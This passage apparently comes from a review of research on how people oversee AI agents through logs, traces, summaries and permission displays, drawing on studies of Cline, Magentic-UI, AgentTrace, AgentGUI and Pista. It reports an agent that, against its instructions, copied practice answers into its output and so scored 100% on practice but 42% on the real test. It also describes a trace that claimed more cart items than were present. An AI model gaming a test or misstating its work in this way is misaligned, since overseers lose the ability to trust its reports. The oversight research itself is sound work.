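For *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), Catalan, Monderin and colleagues watched four software engineers use Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that found a particular Excel file and copied its data into a new one. All four engaged closely with the task at the start, and three read carefully through the conversation that led to the plan. Once Cline began working, two of them looked away from the laptop until the agent produced results or asked a question. Another responded to the output with the remark that became the paper's title. At the end, the engineers judged the work mainly by whether the new Excel file looked right.

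The engineers then answered questions without access to the code. None correctly recalled how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first one did.

The study had only four people, one task and no comparison group, so it describes a few sessions and doesn't establish what people usually pay attention to. The number of functions is also a poor test, since someone can check a script properly without counting them. But if the pattern is common, important facts are better placed in the plan and the final result than in the text that scrolls past in between. In the folder run, that would mean naming the deleted files in the closing message.

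Successful work doesn't show that the user understood it either. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot on unfamiliar code, then asked them to explain their process and solution. Test results and understanding matched for eight of them. One of the other two passed most tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well. The groups of developers who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves. The sample is too small to generalize from, but this finding is a reason not to count asking the agent to check its work as checking by the user.

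### What people asked to see

Apple researchers Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied people's preferences more directly in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*. They first reviewed nine agents and interviewed eight design and AI practitioners, and produced a taxonomy with 21 subcategories in four categories: the user's request, explanation of the agent's activity, user control, and the user's expectations. The explanation category separates where the agent is acting, what it is doing, why, what comes next, the overall plan, and whether the agent is running, waiting or finished. The taxonomy lists options without ranking them.

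In one study, 20 Apple employees used what appeared to be a web agent but was actually a researcher in another room controlling the mouse and keyboard. Half booked vacation rentals and half shopped online. The researcher carried out some tasks correctly, made deliberate mistakes in others, and took some risky actions.

| Type of run | Example | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Finding a rental for two adults and a dog | Progress, time taken, whether each step worked, and a short summary at the end |
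| Ambiguous request | Several places called Springfield | A question, or a sensible guess if little depended on it |
| Agent stuck | Searching in a loop for an unavailable option | A notification and a way to redirect the agent |
| Wrong result | Selecting the wrong dates | A mark where the error happened, an explanation, and a way back to an earlier step |
| Risky action | Making a payment or contacting customer service | Information as it happened and a request for permission before the final step |

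The paper groups these answers by theme and doesn't count them, so the table shows a range of requests rather than majority views. Participants disagreed on several points, including whether the agent should always present a plan. One participant wanted to see only the points where the agent had to make a decision, and didn't care to hear that it had clicked the only button on a page.

The requests about wrong results are the hardest to meet, because software can mark an error only after detecting it. An agent that picks the wrong dates without detecting the error would show the same signs of success as one that picks the right dates.

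Participants also said that an agent's actions should always be visible on screen, but generally agreed that they wouldn't watch them in full detail in real life. One pointed out that a stop button isn't enough if nobody is looking. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher encouraged people to look during the study. All the participants worked at Apple and already knew something about these agents.

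### Misunderstandings about permissions and lasting changes

A less uniform group took part in *What Did It Actually Do* (2026), by Peng and Li, which concerns OpenClaw, an agent that can work on a user's own computer. The 16 people interviewed ranged from nontechnical users to experts who had deployed such agents. Many misunderstood one or more of the following:

- **Permissions.** Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", add-ons that can bring in instructions, code and other software. Twelve participants often recognized that skills could be risky but had no clear idea of what one could do. Some thought of their documents and passwords for online services, but overlooked browser data and system settings.
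- **Actions.** Some assumed that the agent would ask before each important step, and realized only during the interview that it might carry on by itself.
- **Lasting effects.** Participants doubted that they could tell what an agent had changed. Many were also unsure whether uninstalling it would remove the software it had added, the credentials it had saved or the tasks it had left running.

They wanted a way to find out what had happened afterwards, as well as warnings beforehand. Peng and Li designed a display called AgentTrace with five views, which might show the folder run like this:

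| View | Example from the folder run |
|---|---|
| Timeline | The five steps, each of which opens to show its calls |
| Resources touched | `survey (1).csv`: moved, read to line 20, deleted |
| Permission history | The account that sent the report, and whether the user approved the email |
| Reason for each action | The request to tidy up, followed by the two partial reads |
| Lasting changes | Two files deleted, nine moved, four renamed, one report edited, one email sent |

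The last view would suit the folder's owner well, because it leaves out all 22 reads and lists every type of change in one place.

Twelve other people then inspected three prepared runs, using both a mock-up of AgentTrace and an ordinary summary with a simplified log. They answered 84.7% of factual questions correctly with AgentTrace and 61.3% with the summary and log. With AgentTrace, they also found more of the risky actions (3.8 out of 5, against 2.1) and made better cleanup plans (scored 3.4 out of 4, against 1.6). With the summary and log, people often noticed that the agent had installed software but missed that it had changed a settings file or left a service running.

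These are large differences, but AgentTrace had separate panels for several of the topics participants were asked about. The simplified log may also have contained fewer facts, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from a better layout and how much from more information. Participants rated their trust as better calibrated with AgentTrace, but this is weak evidence because calibration depends on whether their trust matched the agent's actual safety.

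Some participants found the view showing the agent's reasons hard to follow. Technical detail can also mislead people. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a participant mistook a page's accessibility tree, a text description of its elements, for the agent's reasoning and gave a wrong account of what the agent had done.

### When practitioners look more closely

Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners about what changes how closely they watch an agent. 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and 63.6% said they checked unexpected permission requests more carefully. Once an agent had proved reliable, 31.8% said they watched it less closely.

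Lack of time can override all of this. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work, read none of the agent's code, and shipped it once it passed a test. Among respondents, 42.1% said that time, fatigue or information overload sometimes led them to skip the agent's reasoning or read less of it.

Yet 57.9% wanted lasting information or audit logs. The percentages correspond to 45 and 62 of the 107 respondents, so they could describe two entirely separate groups, and the survey doesn't show that people ask for records they won't read. A log can also be worth keeping even if its owner opens it only after something has gone wrong.

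Many people read only part of a permission request. In one survey, 31.8% said they checked the file it named, 25.2% said they checked the command or title, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, although 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions. Both figures are self-reported, and the gap between them suggests that answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

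### Experts and non-experts

Technical knowledge helps people name the risks, but those who have it don't always inspect the record. In Peng and Li's interviews, nontechnical users tended to rely on a friend or a paid installer. Technical users knew about protections such as sandboxes, but some couldn't explain what these would protect. Even experienced users inspected skills only selectively.

Familiarity with the particular task may matter more than general expertise. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said that with an unfamiliar code library, "I usually will have to trust the model." By contrast, a participant in Apple's study wanted an agent to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, even though little was at stake. The developer was describing real work and the Apple participant an imagined task, but unfamiliarity may make people want more detail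 while leaving them less able to use it. More log entries wouldn't have helped the developer much without an explanation of how the library should behave.

Experts may also overestimate what they know. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of practitioners said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, so at least a third must have said both.

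### Watching live and reviewing later

The studies disagree about how often people watch agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely did, while most of the people interviewed for Sidecar often watched to catch errors. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary, but 26.2% watched which files the agent read, and 40.2% sometimes let it run with little monitoring. These answers are compatible because someone can stop an agent after an occasional glance. The Claude Code users who wanted file names restored also described brief checks, in one case during the first three seconds.

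A live display can be short if the full detail is saved for later. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent's reasoning disappeared once the final answer arrived, leaving nothing to review.

People who read the record later have a different problem, because their questions often don't follow the order of events. To compare two findings from a long run, for example, a researcher may have to jump between distant entries and remember what each one contained. Suh and colleagues found that researchers had made their own tables and graphs for questions that were hard to answer from the log.

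### Stated preferences and actual reading

Interviews also favor problems that people have noticed and can remember. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, identified 23 kinds of failure in 163,487 Reddit posts, then surveyed 73 experienced agent users. Without prompting, people often failed to recall the variety of failures they had met, but concrete scenarios helped them remember. They considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. People who said they had never experienced a failure rated it as harder to notice than those who had, and some of them may have experienced it without knowing. A designer who builds only what users request could easily leave out the information that would expose such failures.

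Observing people avoids some problems of relying on their memory, but people can look at something without checking it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study cited by Salerno and colleagues, developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. Their behavior also differed from what they said they intended to do.

When Apple's participants ask for a mark on every error, or practitioners ask for audit logs, their requests show what they expect to find useful, but not whether they would open the extra detail or understand more after reading it. A company could measure how often people open the detail by counting how often they expand an entry. To measure understanding, it would need to ask them questions with known answers, such as which file the agent deleted after reading only 20 lines.

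## Experiments on which level of detail improves understanding

Some experiments tested people's understanding by asking them to find a fact in the record of an agent's run, and others by asking whether the agent's answer was right. Displays that helped with one task often did little for the other.

### Errors missed with the standard trace

The three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues come closest to the problem in the folder run. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used runs of Magentic-UI, the web agent with four layers of detail.

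In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could use every part of the display. They could also edit the agent's plan and try again.

| Task | Wrong results | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 | The cart held fewer items than the trace claimed |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the relevant recipes |
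| Calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's price that it couldn't find |

The agent estimated the child's price in six runs. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The table therefore reflects the agent's limits as well as the errors people missed.

Participants found the text long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway, so a clearer display wouldn't have helped this person.

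### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- **Flowchart.** The agent's main actions appear in order, connected by arrows.
- **Citation.** A short text justifies the answer and describes the process, with underlined phrases that open screenshots.
- **Specification.** A checklist shows which requirements the answer meets, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

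For the folder run, a flowchart would show "Compare files" leading to "Remove duplicates". A specification might show "Duplicates removed" as done but also list the assumption that files with the same first 20 lines are identical.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished runs with each design. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Correct when the agent was wrong | Correct when the agent was right | Average time |
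|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

The specification looks best, but each design was tested on different tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier to check. People also spent about a third longer with it and consulted the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design. Some of the specification's advantage may have come from that extra reading.

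Participants liked the full trace least on average, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

### Why a reasonable process persuaded people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed "logical", and another said they would have followed a similar process.

A right answer and a wrong one can come from the same general process. In the folder run, a careful person would also compare the files and then delete the copies. The flowchart would look the same whether the agent read each file in full or stopped at line 20.

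Bayes' rule shows how little such evidence is worth:

odds of a correct result after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the result is correct / chance of this evidence if it is wrong)

As an invented example, suppose a reasonable outline appears in 95% of correct runs and 90% of wrong ones. Seeing the outline multiplies the odds that a run is correct by only 1.06. Suppose also that the agent read both files in full before 90% of correct deletions but only 10% of wrong ones. Seeing that it did so multiplies the odds that a deletion is correct by 9. The range of lines the agent read can therefore be more useful than a flowchart of the whole run.

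An outline can still reveal a missing step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. People also struggled when a display showed too little of the process, and some found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done.

### A checklist linked to the full trace

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a compromise that added a specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it.

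Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays. The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
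| Time per judgment | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence overall (out of 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy didn't come from catching more errors. The paper's averages imply these counts:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Total correct |
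|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 35 of 48 |
| New interface | 13 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 37 of 48 |

People caught 13 of 24 errors with each display. The sample is too small to show that the displays are equally good, because this result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. People may have caught errors faster with the new interface, but the interval for the difference in speed includes zero.

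The confidence scores are more worrying. With the standard trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05). With the new interface, the scores were 4.82 and 4.71, so confidence no longer helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. This finding is based on only 11 wrong answers accepted with each display, and the lower end of its interval is barely above zero.

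The green ticks are one possible cause. The researchers made the annotations by hand and ticked every requirement that the agent had met according to the trace, even if the trace was wrong. A model that filled in the checklist from the same trace could repeat these errors and make others.

Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so they might catch fewer errors outside the study.

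The agent ran on older models, GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Current agents should make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but users who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for them.

### Finding facts in a long run

The evidence is more encouraging when people already know what to look for. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for long-running agents with separate views for the agent's activity, time use, files and terminal commands. The paper compares this display with the standard dashboard of an agent called Hermes, which arranges the same kinds of information differently.

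Eight people each used AgentGUI to answer 14 or 15 questions about one recorded run, and the dashboard to answer a similar number about another. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031), although one participant's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of that gap. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

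AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds). It charts the time spent on each activity, whereas dashboard users had to work this out from message timestamps. Arranging the same information to suit the question can therefore save users a lot of time.

But the quiz told participants where to find the relevant information, and a user looking for an unknown mistake doesn't have that help. For example, in one of the recorded runs, the agent had to write instructions that would help a model answer medical questions. Against its own instructions, it copied the practice answers into what it wrote. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. Someone could correctly report how long this run took and which files it produced without realizing that the agent had cheated.

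### Following the work step by step

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses after each step so the user can question or change that step.

In an early trial with eight people, very small steps disrupted the work and very large ones were hard to check. Pista therefore stops when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps, and groups the smaller operations in between. If one formula fills 500 cells, Pista shows the formula and the cells it reads and writes instead of highlighting all 500.

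Sixteen people then did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and wrote a summary.

| Measure | Pista | All changes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points covered when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.015). The researchers counted each time a participant mentioned a step, a formula, a specific cell, a reason for a change, or an error. This count measures how much people could say about the work, but someone could explain it in detail and still overlook a wrong formula. The count of detected problems also included some that the tool had pointed out.

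Participants felt more in control with Pista and trusted it more. Sabouri and colleagues see this as a way to build calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the agent's reliability, but their results don't establish that. One participant felt less need to check thoroughly because they trusted Pista more, yet people completed only about half the subtasks with it.

The study also can't isolate the effect of showing steps, because Pista added several features at once. All but one participant used its branches, which let them try a change without losing the original version. Only six used the view of the underlying formulas, the feature that adds the most detail about the agent's work.

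### Longer accounts of a model's reasoning

Larger experiments have tested whether people judge a model's answer better when they can see its reasoning. The experiments didn't involve logs of actions, but such logs are meant to help in the same way.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems with a model's help. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw its full reasoning before each answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer.

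| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Workload out of 100 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

People who saw the full reasoning scored lowest but thought they had done as well as everyone else. This group also used a different model, gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5, and had to press a button to see its answer, so the length of the reasoning may not have caused the low scores. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models may still have explained their answers differently.

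The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is less confounded because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust but didn't improve scores or significantly affect how much people overestimated themselves.

Average workload hardly differed between the groups, but about a tenth of those who saw the full reasoning described the reasoning as a burden. Some asked the model for a shorter version. Across all three groups, people who said they monitored and evaluated their thinking more closely tended to overestimate their scores slightly more.

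The format of the reasoning may matter as well as its length. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people six formats and inserted errors into some of the examples. More people preferred a format that began with a plan (26%) than plain step-by-step text (22%), but they did better with the plain text:

| | Plain steps | Plan first |
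|---|---|---|
| Reported an error in correct reasoning | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| Identified the step containing the error | 95.5% | 57.1% |

Each person checked one problem for errors, once in each format, so the gap in false alarms comes from five people at most. The gap in locating errors is much larger. The result is still another reason not to choose a format by preference, and it suggests that adding a plan can make a mistake harder to find, even when the steps remain visible.

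Format made little difference in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026). Eighteen graduate students saw the reasoning of several models as a graph, a vote or a debate, and answered 82%, 82% and 79% of comprehension questions correctly, respectively. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Whether an explanation includes arguments against an answer may matter more than its level of detail. *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) reports that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. Only a display with arguments for and against the answer helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For call 26, an ordinary explanation would probably give only the argument for deletion, that the first 20 lines match. A display with both sides would also include the argument against, that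 the agent hadn't read the rest.

In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), 68 people checked factual claims with a model's help. Correct reasoning increased their trust and confidence, but so did cues about how certain the model was.

### Earlier research on complete and truthful explanations

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a study of how much a system should explain, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished two properties of an explanation. Soundness is how truthfully each part describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. In an agent's summary, a misstatement reduces soundness and an omission reduces completeness.

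In one experiment, 17 people received song recommendations with explanations on paper. The most truthful version described the program's actual method, which combined 100 decision trees, while the least truthful replaced it with a rule about a single feature of the song. The most complete version included an overview of the whole process and all 15 listeners whose tastes had influenced the recommendation. Less complete versions left out the overview and showed fewer listeners.

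The group with the most complete and truthful explanations had three of the four highest scores on understanding, while most people in the medium group were among the lowest scorers. Kulesza and colleagues had expected medium levels of completeness and soundness (truthfulness) to work best. They concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but very low soundness made the explanations more demanding and reduced trust in them.

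The study had only 17 people in four groups, so it is weak evidence about the best level of detail. It scored people by subtracting their incorrect statements from their correct ones, which could favor those given fuller explanations because they had more correct facts to repeat. A recommender also works in much the same way for every song, so learning its method helps more than it would help a user looking for one unusual action by an agent.

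Research on human-machine teams has also varied the amount of information given, mostly to people supervising automated systems. In a widely used 2014 model by Chen and colleagues, the system shows its goal at the first level of transparency, adds its reasons at the second, and adds the outcome it expects at the third. For call 26, these might be "Removing duplicates", "The first 20 lines match" and "One copy of the survey will remain". The second level would help most here, while the third would repeat the agent's mistake as a prediction.

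Results for such displays are mixed. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), greater transparency led people to use automated advice more accurately and improved decision time, workload and trust. But Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. An average across different systems can hide the fact that some displays help and others don't.

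The type of information may explain some of this variation. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) found that explanations describing a situation had a more positive effect than those telling people what to do. By analogy, "The agent read lines 1–20 of each file" may be more useful than "Safe to delete".

### What the different measures capture

These experiments used the word "understanding" for several abilities. Each requires something different from a person checking the folder run:

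| Outcome | What the person has to do | What can improve without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | Name the two deleted files | Confidence in the summary |
| Detecting an error | Realize that the agent compared only part of the survey files | Speed at finding file names |
| Predicting behavior | Expect the agent to make the same mistake with other long files | Knowledge of this particular run |
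| Well-placed confidence | Be less sure when the evidence is incomplete | Overall trust in the agent |

Finding a fact is easier than detecting an error because the question tells the reader what to look for. With a display that lists every deleted file, a user could answer "Which files did the agent delete?" within seconds. Faster search helps less with detecting the error, because the user also has to wonder whether both files were duplicates, see that the agent read only part of them and recognize why that matters.

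A user who detects an error may still predict the agent's later behavior poorly. They might notice the missing survey responses but blame a one-time fault, when the agent always compares only the first 20 lines. None of the experiments with agent traces asked people to predict what the agent would do next. The earlier study of game-playing agents came closer by having people choose the better player.

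Time and workload are harder to interpret because a low figure can be good or bad. People may finish sooner because they found the evidence quickly or because they saw a row of green ticks and stopped checking. In the study of four approval interfaces, for example, the quickest display to use also led to the most unsafe approvals.

Even accuracy can mislead when it combines judgments of right answers with judgments of wrong ones. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong, a user who accepts everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. A useful test therefore measures how many wrong answers people catch and how many right ones they reject. It should also record confidence separately for each kind of judgment, because an overall average would have hidden the high confidence of people who accepted wrong answers in the final trace study.
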